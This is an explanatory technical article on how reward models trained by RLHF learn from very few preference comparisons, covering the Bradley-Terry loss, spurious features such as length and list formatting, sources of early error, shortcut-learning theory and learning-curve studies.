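# What a reward model learns from the first hundred comparisons

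## How a reward model is trained, and what "the first hundred comparisons" can mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model learns to write responses that people prefer. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can choose between two answers, and a reward model learns from these choices. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. Public datasets hold tens of thousands to millions of comparisons. A hundred is tiny by that standard, but it is roughly what one person can label in a day or two, so it matters what a network can learn from so few.

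### From one comparison to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a comparison in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other is long, cheerful and wrong. It gives the number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250 (the real figures are 538 and 270). The people who wrote the comparison marked the short, honest response as better, but the reward models that Bai and colleagues had trained strongly favoured the long one. The comparison was a test item, but it can illustrate a training step just as well.

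Developers start with a base model, a language model pretrained to predict the next word. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, they add a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number, r.

The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r gives the form that reward models use:

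P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a lead of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a lead of 2 it has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 3.1 is meaningful only relative to another score.

Training then lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) on each comparison. Suppose the network gives the honest election answer 0.4 and the wrong one 1.9. The difference is −1.5, so the predicted chance that a person picks the honest answer is 18%, and the loss is 1.70. The update raises the first score and lowers the second, and its strength is proportional to the probability the network had put on the wrong outcome, here 82%. If the difference later becomes +1.5, the loss falls to 0.20 and the update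 is much weaker. The formula has no term for honesty or electors. The two responses differ in length, tone, confidence and accuracy, and any of these could affect the score. Which of them tends to affect it first is a question for theory.

Once trained, the model supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, or it picks the best of several candidate responses. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a rule instead, such as whether the program passes its tests. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often fail to capture complex preferences.

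As Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a label marks the chosen answer only as better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Labelers also disagree. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their researchers and their crowdworkers. At the InstructGPT rate, a second labeler would reverse about 27 of a hundred labels.

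### Three different hundreds

"The first hundred comparisons" can describe three different situations, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

A team may have only a hundred comparisons in total and train a complete model on them. Lambert says the most common practice is a single pass over the data, since more passes risk overfitting. With 16 comparisons per update, one pass over a hundred is about six updates. The team therefore has to choose between barely changing the network and training it repeatedly on the same examples.

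The first hundred comparisons may instead be the start of a much longer run, where a single update can include all of them. Liu and colleagues used batches of 256 comparisons in early experiments and 10,240 in their final runs, on 26 million comparisons. At the larger size, a hundred comparisons make up about 1% of the first update, so the network never learns from those hundred alone. Researchers who study "early" training usually can't look this early either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) saved their first snapshot after 1,000 updates of 16 comparisons each, or 16,000 comparisons.

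Finally, a large dataset may contain a hundred comparisons of one kind, such as a hundred about medicine doses among 80,000 about everything. What the network learns from them depends heavily on the other 79,900. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A hundred harmlessness comparisons in a large helpfulness dataset would therefore have to counteract a strong tendency to score the more harmful response higher.

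Evidence from the start of a long training run sometimes applies to training on a small dataset. Bai and colleagues typically trained for one pass at a fixed learning rate (the size of each update), and they note that their learning curves therefore also give a sense of how accuracy grows with the size of the dataset. A decaying learning rate weakens that inference, because at the hundredth comparison the rate is still high in a long run but already low in a run of only a hundred. Very large batches invalidate it. Neither a small dataset nor the start of a long run has much bearing on the hundred medicine questions, because a model may handle those well as a result of thousands of comparisons on related subjects.

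The number of prompts or conversations behind a hundred comparisons also varies. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so a hundred comparisons could come from about 17 prompts or from only three. Pairs from the same prompt overlap so much that the reward model overfit in a single pass when they were shuffled into the dataset as independent examples. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update. Bai and colleagues got about four comparisons from a typical conversation, so a hundred of theirs come from about 25 conversations.

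The first hundred comparisons that people label are not always the first hundred that a network is trained on. Companies that sell preference data deliver it in weekly batches, and Lambert warns buyers to expect to throw out more of the early batches because of poor quality. Shuffling then changes the order of the remaining comparisons.

### Intended and spurious features

An intended feature is a property the labeler cares about, such as correctness. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the labels but that the labeler doesn't care about. The standard examples are length and formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a question about the health benefits of exercise. A plain answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in one sentence. Putting the same three benefits in a numbered list changes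 the formatting and almost nothing else. Padding a short answer about the heart, muscles and stress with phrases like "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification" can make it several times as long.

Length is a difficult case because it is sometimes a good reason to prefer an answer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF, that a longer output may simply be more informative. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), summaries had to fit in 24 to 48 tokens (word fragments), and labelers tended to prefer the longer ones. With so little room, a few extra words can hold another fact. To estimate how much of its models' advantage came from length, the team fitted a regression that predicted the human choice from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then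 set the effect of length to zero.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021) changed the question put to labelers. They judged which summary made better use of its token budget, where each summary's budget was its own length, so a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens. Length then had an insignificant effect on their judgments. Whether length is spurious therefore depends partly on what labelers are asked, and the reasonable definition of spurious length is length beyond what is useful.

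Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected human votes on a hundred such pairs per feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, but on only about 15% for list structure. People seem to like lists too, so a reward model that scores lists higher has partly learned something true about its labelers. It errs when it favors lists too strongly or where prose would serve better.

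### Four sources of early error

When a reward model trained on few comparisons scores a padded answer above a correct one, the mistake could have come from any of four sources. More data affects each source differently.

Sampling error is coincidence in a small set of comparisons, which a reward model can learn as if it were a real pattern. A property that differs between the two responses in every pair but has no bearing on quality, such as whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet, will match 60 or more of a hundred labels about 3% of the time. Among a thousand unrelated properties, around 28 would match this well, and a language model's internal state has room for thousands. Over 10,000 comparisons, a 60% match essentially never happens by luck alone.

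A dataset confound is a correlation that runs through the whole data source. Holiday photographs give a sunny impression of Norway because people take out their cameras when the sun shines, and ten thousand photographs are as misleading as ten. Bharadwaj and colleagues found something like this in a 2,500-comparison sample of the Skywork data, which underlies many open reward models. Where one answer was structured as a list and the other was not, the structured one had won 65.5% of the time. Another million comparisons from the same source would just establish that figure more precisely. (As the votes on rewritten answers suggest, some of the 65.5% is probably honest liking for lists, which is what makes confounds hard to clean out.)

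A reward model inherits bias from its base model before training on the first comparison. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons but built on different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". In their own training runs, the gap between the two families was widest at the start, though their first snapshot came at 16,000 comparisons. Nobody measured the gap at a hundred, but it is hard to see why it would be smaller there.

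Order dependence means that the same comparisons in a different order produce a different final model. Suppose two people each spend twenty hours typing with two fingers and twenty hours with a touch-typing teacher, but in opposite orders. The one who started with the teacher will probably end up the better typist. In a single pass through the data, each comparison acts on the network only once, in whatever state earlier comparisons have left it, so order could affect the final model, but the size of the effect in reward models has to be measured.

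Experiments can distinguish these four sources of error. If we train on a second random hundred comparisons from the same source, a sampling error should change, while a dataset confound should reappear. If we keep the data and change the base model, an inherited bias will change too. If we reshuffle the same comparisons and keep everything else fixed, including the random seed for the new layer, any difference at the end of training is due to order. An error can also have more than one source. For example, a base model may already favour lists before it is trained on a dataset in which lists win. Only an experiment that varies the base model or the dataset, one at a time, can then show how much each contributes.

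### How little a hundred test comparisons can establish

Researchers score a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. The measured accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by about one standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error of right-or-wrong scores as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test comparisons. At 50% accuracy and a hundred comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so here it runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

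Five points is a lot on this scale. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on labelers whose choices they had trained on, around 22 points better than guessing and close to the rate at which those labelers agreed with each other. On labelers they had not trained on, the same models scored 69.6%. An 80% chance of detecting that 2.8-point gap at the 95% confidence level would require about 4,100 test comparisons from each group. Lambert suggests a small held-out test of 50 to 200 examples for people tuning a reward model. Near 50% accuracy, a test of that size has a standard error between 7 and 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a broken model but too large to rank two decent ones.

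Miller advises running two models on the same test items and analysing the differences item by item, which can reduce the error. For two models near 70% on a hundred comparisons, the standard error of the gap between them is about 6.5 points if the tests are separate, and about 4.6 if the tests are shared and the models' results correlate at 0.5. Related items can increase the error. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive estimate, which treats the questions as independent. A hundred test comparisons that come from three ranked prompts could have the same problem.

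The formula is less reliable when n is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated hundred-item tests with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Near 50%, the Wilson interval (40.4% to 59.6%) differs only slightly from the usual one. The difference matters more at the extremes. If a model gets all hundred items right, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

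The choice of training comparisons also affects measured accuracy. Testing a model trained on a hundred comparisons against 10,000 others can measure its accuracy to within half a percentage point, but a second model trained on a different hundred may still score several points higher or lower. Measuring that variation requires repeating the training on new sets of a hundred comparisons.

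## Theory: which features are learned first

The simplest possible reward model consists of a few measured features of each response and a weight for each feature, with no neural network. Its first update can be written in one line of algebra that largely explains how a model can learn length before correctness. Real reward models have to extract their features from text, and theorists have only partly worked out how that changes the result.

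### The first update

Let a response's score be the weighted sum of its features. For each comparison, write Δf for a feature's value in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one, and call the difference between the two scores the gap. The comparison then moves the feature's weight by η × (1 − σ(gap)) × Δf, where η is the learning rate. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, the factor 1 − σ(gap) vanishes as the model becomes confident of the right choice. But if all the weights start at zero, all the gaps are zero too, and the factor is ½ for every comparison. The first update, averaged over the comparisons, therefore gives

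weight = (η / 2) × average of Δf

The average depends on how often the two responses differ in the feature, how reliably the difference predicts which response is chosen, and how large the difference is. A feature can have a large average just because the responses often differ in it.

Suppose that one answer is longer in every pair, and that the longer one wins 59.6% of the time. If we code the difference in length as +1 when the chosen answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the average is 0.596 − 0.404 = 0.192. Suppose also that only one answer has a factual error in 10% of pairs, and that the correct answer wins 95% of those. The average difference in correctness, coded the same way, is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.09.

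| Feature | Pairs in which it differs | Wins when it differs | Average difference | Weight after one update (η = 1) | Weight at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 59.6% | 0.192 | 0.096 | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 10% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.045 | 2.94 |

After the first update, the weight on length is about twice the weight on correctness. Training to convergence reverses the order. If we treat the two features separately, each weight converges to the value at which the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. That value is the log-odds, which is ln(0.596/0.404) = 0.39 for length and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for correctness.

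With η = 1 and each update averaging over the whole data source, the length weight gets halfway to its final value by the third update, while the correctness weight takes about sixty. The correctness weight overtakes the length weight at the ninth update. A single pass over a hundred comparisons gives only about six updates, after which length stands at 0.32 and correctness at 0.25, so the model would still score a longer wrong answer above a shorter right one. The exact crossing point has no significance for real networks, since a larger learning rate brings it forward, but the reason for the delay is more general. Only a tenth of the comparisons affect the correctness weight, so it initially rises more slowly than the length weight, even though its final value is higher.

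The first update's effect on the score gap grows with the square of a feature's scale. If the length difference were ±10 instead of ±1, the update would make the weight ten times as large. The score would then multiply that weight by a length difference that is also ten times as large, so the effect on the gap would be a hundred times as large. The same square appears in several of the theorems below.

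None of this depends on having few comparisons, so length in this example is a dataset confound as well as a feature learned early. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes by which a spurious feature gains weight in a linear model of this kind. Either its average difference is not zero, as with length here, or it correlates with an intended feature and picks up some of that feature's predictive signal. Both routes depend only on the distribution of comparisons, so adding more comparisons from the same distribution removes neither. The first update depends only on averages, so only the first route can operate then. Correlations between features matter from the second update on.

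### What a sample of a hundred adds

The figures so far are averages over the whole data source. A sample of a hundred comparisons contains only about ten in which a factual error separates the answers. If the correct answer wins all ten, which happens with a probability of about 0.6 (0.95 to the tenth power), increasing the weight on correctness always lowers the loss, so no finite weight is optimal. Training has to stop somewhere, so the final weight depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and any penalty on large weights. These ten results can't be used to tell whether correctness decides 95% of such pairs or all of them. If the correct answer loses even once, the best weight is finite. It is 2.2 with nine wins out of ten and 1.4 with eight.

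For length the problem is the opposite one. There are plenty of relevant comparisons, but each carries little information. A win rate has the same standard error as a test accuracy, so if the longer answer wins with probability p, its expected lead over 50% reaches two standard errors when

n = 4p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

At a win rate of 55.7%, the expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 304 comparisons. At 59.6% this takes about 105 comparisons, and at 63.1% about 54. All three rates come from ordinary preference datasets. Because the lead varies from sample to sample, a particular sample of that size has only about an even chance of showing a lead of two standard errors. Raising that chance to four in five takes roughly twice as many comparisons, or about 210 at 59.6%.

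An irrelevant feature can appear to predict the labels as well as a real one does. It matches 60 or more of a hundred labels about 3% of the time, and 40 or fewer just as often, so among 20 such features about one will land at least two standard errors from chance. With a real 59.6% preference for length, the longer response wins 60 or more comparisons in only about half of all samples. Anyone searching a hundred comparisons for features that predict the labels would therefore have trouble telling a preference for length from a coincidence.

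Ten wins out of ten for correctness is 3.2 standard errors from chance, against 1.9 for the typical length result, so a statistician would trust correctness first. Gradient descent usually gives length the larger first step, because the update depends on the average difference, regardless of how certain that average is. The average also varies from sample to sample. If the two features vary independently, correctness will get the larger first step in about one in six samples of a hundred comparisons.

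### The same arithmetic in a language model

A language model is very different from a linear model with hand-picked features, but its last layer is also linear. Im and Li (2024) used this in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* to analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic loss, but replaces the score with a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training.

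The test case was a set of statements Anthropic had collected, each expressing a personality trait or an opinion. They cover many personas, including agreeableness, risk seeking and belief in total utilitarianism, with 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that don't. The prompt is "Is the following statement something you would say?", and training teaches the model to prefer "Yes" for statements that fit the persona and "No" for those that don't.

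Im and Li call a persona distinguishable if the model's internal states for the two groups are far apart before training. For persona i, let b_i be the average internal state over the fitting statements minus the average over the others. Distinguishability is the length of this arrow. When several personas train together, the first DPO update is proportional to the mean of their arrows, b̄, and the improvement on persona i is proportional to the dot product of b̄ and b_i. Dividing by the length of b̄ and the length of the longest arrow, b*, gives what they call the priority level:

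P_i = (b̄ · b_i) / (‖b̄‖ ‖b*‖)

If two personas have arrows at right angles and one arrow is twice as long as the other, their priority levels are 0.89 for the longer arrow and 0.22 for the shorter. The persona that is twice as distinguishable improves about four times as much, the same square relationship as in the length example. If a short arrow points partly against a long one, its priority can be negative, and the first update then makes the model worse at that persona.

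The experiments agree with the formula. When Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on five personas, the training loss fell faster for the more distinguishable ones. The least distinguishable was "subscribes to average utilitarianism" and the most distinguishable was "subscribes to Buddhism". When they trained pairs of personas together, the loss curves separated widely for a pair with a large priority gap and stayed close for a pair with a small one. The results were similar when they updated all the model's parameters and when they used Mistral-7B.

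The theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. It assumes that only the output layer changes, and its main result, Theorem 4.1, is an upper bound. After t updates the output layer has moved by at most 6β′ηt·d^(Δ − 1/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the internal state, d^Δ is the distinguishability and β′ is a rescaled β. This bound limits how fast the weights can move for a less distinguishable persona, but it doesn't prove that they move faster for a more distinguishable one. The evidence for that comes from the measurements, in which the weights did move faster, and from a second theorem, which guarantees a minimum rate of progress only when the internal states within each group vary little. Im and Li also caution that their findings may not apply to methods other than DPO, although they expect distinguishability to have similar effects there.

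The first-update formula is the most useful part for a hundred comparisons. It uses sample averages, so it holds for a hundred examples as well as for the thousand behind each persona, though the smaller sample is noisier. A similar formula holds for a reward model. If developers start the new linear layer at zero, the first update changes only that layer, because the gradient reaches the base model through the layer's weights, which are zero. The layer moves in the direction of the average difference between the internal states of chosen and rejected responses. A feature's "scale" here is how far the internal state shifts when the feature changes, and this comes from pretraining. If a few hundred extra words shift the state a lot and a wrong number of electors shifts it slightly, length starts with an advantage that doesn't come from the labels.

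### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. Spurious features cause the most trouble when they are less predictive than the intended feature but more available.

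Their experiments used artificial data, where they could set both properties. Each example contained two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut, which they scaled up or down and mixed into a list of 100 inputs. The networks trained on 3,200 examples. When both features picked the right class 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but 64 times as large, they still relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with the usual nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

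Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They drew a circle and a square, each in a colour that indicated the class, and an image classifier relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. In photographs of birds, they made the background less available by shrinking it or removing its colour, and the classifier got better at recognising birds on misleading backgrounds.

They also proved two theorems about very wide two-layer networks. In a linear network, the fitted function has no bias towards the more available feature. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs on and set negative ones to zero), the fitted function is biased, and when the two features are equally predictive, the bias always favours the more available one. The proofs approximate the ReLU network with a simpler function and assume that examples of each class lie close together.

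The first theorem is consistent with the arithmetic above, where a tenfold change of scale had a hundredfold effect in a linear model, because the theorem is about the fitted function and the arithmetic is about the first update. If we multiply a feature by ten in a linear model and train to convergence without a penalty on large weights, the weight ends up ten times smaller and the predictions don't change. Scale affects only the predictions before convergence. A reward model that gets six updates doesn't converge, so scale affects it even where its features are linear. A nonlinear network also has a bias that remains after convergence.

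Availability is harder to measure than predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) surveys the competing definitions. Some researchers count the straight pieces in the boundary that a feature draws between classes. Others count the parameters needed to learn the feature, or measure how well a linear readout can recover it from the network before training. Paren thinks these definitions all measure something like the information needed to describe the feature, and will usually agree. The linear readout is the natural choice for a reward model, because the layer added to the base model is itself a linear readout. Under this definition, availability depends on both the feature and the base model. Correctness is far more available in a model that already represents whether a claim is true than in one that doesn't.

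Which features a network learns also depends on its architecture. Paren trained Transformers, the design behind current language models, and plain feedforward networks on puzzles in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits has an odd or even number of ones. More bits make the feature less available, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive. The Transformers coped better with noisy labels but struggled with low-availability features, even highly predictive ones. The feedforward networks showed the opposite pattern. If this carries over to reward models, a Transformer should be fairly good at learning a 59.6% regularity and fairly bad at learning a rare, complicated one. But Paren's networks started from random weights and typically saw thousands of examples, so the result applies only by analogy to a pretrained model given a hundred comparisons.

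### The cost of a complicated feature

Predictivity and availability pull in different directions, and neither definition tells us at what point one outweighs the other. A theory of data compression does give a number. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels, an idea known as minimum description length. Someone who wants to send N labels to a friend who already has the inputs can first send a rule for predicting the labels, and then send corrections where the rule fails. The total cost in bits is

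cost = L(rule) + N × (average of −log₂ of the probability that the rule gives the true label)

The first part of the description, which states the rule, has a fixed length. The second part, which encodes the labels given the rule, gets longer as the number of labels, N, grows. A simple, mediocre rule therefore gives the shortest total description when N is small. An elaborate, accurate rule gives a shorter one once N times the reduction in length per label exceeds the extra length of the rule.

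The example with length and correctness shows how this works. Without any rule, each label costs 1 bit. A rule based on length alone brings this down to 0.973 bits, and a rule based on correctness alone to 0.929, so correctness saves about 0.045 bits more per comparison. Over a hundred comparisons that is 4.5 bits, which buys very little description. If the correctness rule took 50 bits more to describe than the length rule, it would become the cheaper one at about 1,100 comparisons. If it took only 4 bits more, correctness would beat length from about 90 comparisons on. (Both bit counts are invented. The savings follow from the win rates.)

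Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a network learn complicated rules from less data, because the network has already absorbed much of the structure in its pretraining data. That gives some reason to hope that a hundred comparisons can teach a strong base model more than a preference for length. But pretraining could just as well make a spurious rule easier to learn, and the account can't predict anything unless we already know how hard each rule is for the network to learn.

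Whether a small dataset helps or hurts depends on whether the intended feature or the spurious one is simpler. In the familiar case, the spurious feature is simple and fairly predictive, while the intended feature is more complicated and more predictive. Training on little data then favours the spurious feature, and more data corrects the error. The opposite happens when the intended feature is simpler but the spurious one predicts the labels better. The model learns the intended feature from a small dataset, which provides too little evidence to outweigh the spurious feature's complexity, and shifts to the spurious feature as the dataset grows. A preference dataset might contain such a spurious feature if labelers mostly preferred responses from one language model, and that model had subtle stylistic habits that take thousands of examples to recognise.

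To test both predictions, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. In the first test, the digit's shape always matched the label, while its colour matched only 75% of the time. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape.

In the second test, random label flips limited the digit's shape to 85% accuracy. Colour alone was useless because there were two colour codes, one the reverse of the other. A pattern in the last column of pixels indicated which code applied, with fifty different patterns for each code. A network that memorised all hundred patterns could combine them with colour and beat 85%. As the account predicts, networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the patterns with more data.

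Across many variants of these tests, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As predicted, weakening the correlation between colour and label made the first switch happen earlier, and adding more patterns delayed the second. The theory predicts sudden switches because it compares rules that each use one kind of feature, but the networks switched gradually, mixing features around the switching points.

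The high correlation is less surprising given how the researchers measured each rule's length. They couldn't calculate it directly, so they trained networks on data in which only one feature carried information and added up the excess loss until learning levelled off. A rule therefore counted as simple if a network learned it from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone, together with how predictive each feature is, determines which one it uses when it can choose. That is still useful, and someone could measure it for a reward model. The experiments include small training sets, with ten runs at each size up to 500 examples. But the networks had two hidden layers and no pretraining, and the task's features were cleanly separable. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that in realistic tasks with many partly predictive features, networks could blend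 features instead of switching between them.

### Theorems about early training

The compression account compares networks that have finished training on datasets of different sizes. Several theorems instead describe a single network's first updates, and their conditions look much like the first-update formula.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network trained on examples that are each the sum of an intended feature, a spurious feature and noise. Early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of updates, the square of the feature's magnitude, and its correlation with the label. This correlation is the share of all examples in which the feature appears with one class minus the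 share in which it appears with the other. If the product of these three quantities is much larger for the spurious feature than for the intended one, the spurious feature increasingly determines the output.

A second theorem covers the end of this nearly linear phase, when a feature's influence depends on its noise relative to its magnitude. If the spurious feature has much less relative noise than the intended one, and few examples break the spurious pattern, the output for typical examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature, even if the intended feature predicts the class better. Yang and colleagues saw this in a small image network trained on coloured digits, 99.5% of which had the colour assigned to their class. For the first two passes through the data, colour almost completely determined the network's output.

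These theorems assume squared error instead of the logistic loss, and more training examples than input dimensions. For an internal state with 4,096 dimensions, the size in Llama-2-7B, they would require more than 4,096 examples, so they don't apply to a hundred comparisons.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, state a compact version of the condition. Let α be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and the intended feature. The network learns the spurious feature first if

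β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

At α = 0.596, the bracket is 0.192, so length would have to be more than 5.2 times as strong as the intended feature to be learned first. At α = 0.95, being 11% stronger would be enough. The right-hand side has no factor for predictivity because the intended feature in this model is present in every example and always agrees with the label. In the running example, correctness differs in only a tenth of pairs, with an average difference of 0.09. With that factor on the right-hand side, length can be learned first with less than half the strength of correctness.

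While the condition holds, the expected loss early in training is below ln 2 (the loss of a coin flip) for examples that follow the spurious pattern and above ln 2 for those that break it. A reward model in this phase would thus do worse than guessing on comparisons where the shorter answer is better. The proof again assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly and a simplified model of the data. To illustrate this, Fazla and Hashemi trained an image classifier on birds and fed it the bird and the background separately every few passes. Its response to the background levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird.

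*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) drops the near-linear approximation and uses the logistic loss, which reward models also use. The inputs are lists of d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ, so neither bit alone predicts the label, and the average difference that drives a linear model's first update is zero for both. A third bit agrees with the label in all but a small share λ of examples.

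In this setting, a two-layer network learns the third bit first and exponentially fast. The intended feature also grows by a constant factor per update, but it falls behind immediately because its initial updates are smaller by a factor of about √d. Its growth then stalls. Once the network confidently predicts most examples from the third bit, the factor 1 − σ(gap) is close to zero for those examples, so they cause almost no further change in the network, including in how well it learns the intended feature. If the third bit were uninformative, the network would learn the intended feature after a certain number of updates. After the same number of updates in this setting, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples that follow the third bit and close to zero on the exceptions.

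The proof requires a nearly perfect spurious correlation, with λ shrinking towards zero as the inputs get longer. It also requires a fresh batch of examples for every update, with far more examples in each batch than bits in each input. The correlation between length and preference in preference data is much weaker, since a 59.6% win rate for the longer response corresponds to λ = 0.404.

With a weaker correlation, there are enough exceptions to counteract the growth of the spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but in their simulations the spurious feature overshoots and then shrinks, which lets the intended feature develop. The network still retains the spurious feature. With 100 bits and batches of 5,000, several of the network's units learned the intended feature at around the 500th update, after about 2.5 million examples. In a simplified version with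 a single unit and no intended feature, they show that the spurious feature's contribution settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.404 that is 0.39, the same as the length weight at convergence in the linear model.

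## Learning curves: how accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

The theory explains which features a reward model tends to learn first, but not how well a real one predicts preferences after a hundred comparisons or ten thousand. To measure this, researchers train the same model on datasets of different sizes and plot the results as a learning curve. Most of these curves start well above a hundred comparisons, probably because the researchers already have tens of thousands and want to know whether to buy more.

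### A threshold at 2,000 comparisons

The best-known curve comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed more labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" labeler. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept 10,000 pairs for testing. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

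In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size had a loss barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data, they all improved, and larger models generally improved faster. But the larger models didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass that threshold. The researchers note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so it may be an artifact of the setup.

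One pass over 2,000 comparisons gives a model few examples and few updates, and either could explain the poor results. To find out which, the team trained models on the same 2,000 comparisons for four passes and on 8,000 comparisons for one pass, which takes the same number of updates.

| Comparisons | Passes | Loss on held-out comparisons | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | – | 0.693 | – |
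| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The extra passes barely changed the loss and made no difference to the gold scores of the responses the models selected, while new comparisons helped a lot. Too few updates therefore cannot be the only reason that 2,000 comparisons were not enough. A different learning rate or a better base model might still have got more out of the same 2,000.

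A model can learn something and still have a loss near 0.693, because the loss depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their direction. For example, a model that ranks 65% of pairs correctly, but with gaps of only 0.05, has a loss of 0.686. Gao and colleagues also took the response each model scored highest out of 1,000 and looked up its gold score, which depends only on how the model orders the responses. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, the chosen responses were hardly better than random ones.

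That is a harsh test, though, because the top response out of a thousand is an extreme case. A model that has learned only that longer answers tend to be better may do fairly well on ordinary pairs and still pick a response that is far too long from the thousand. So a reward model with modest but real knowledge of preferences could fail on both measures.

### The square root of a logarithm

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The team recorded the highest average gold score each model reached, relative to a random response. This measures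 how useful the reward model is for selection and doesn't translate directly into accuracy.

The gain grew roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

Here M is the number of training comparisons, and K is a KL divergence that measures how far the selection moves the output from what the language model would have written unaided. Picking the best of N responses gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

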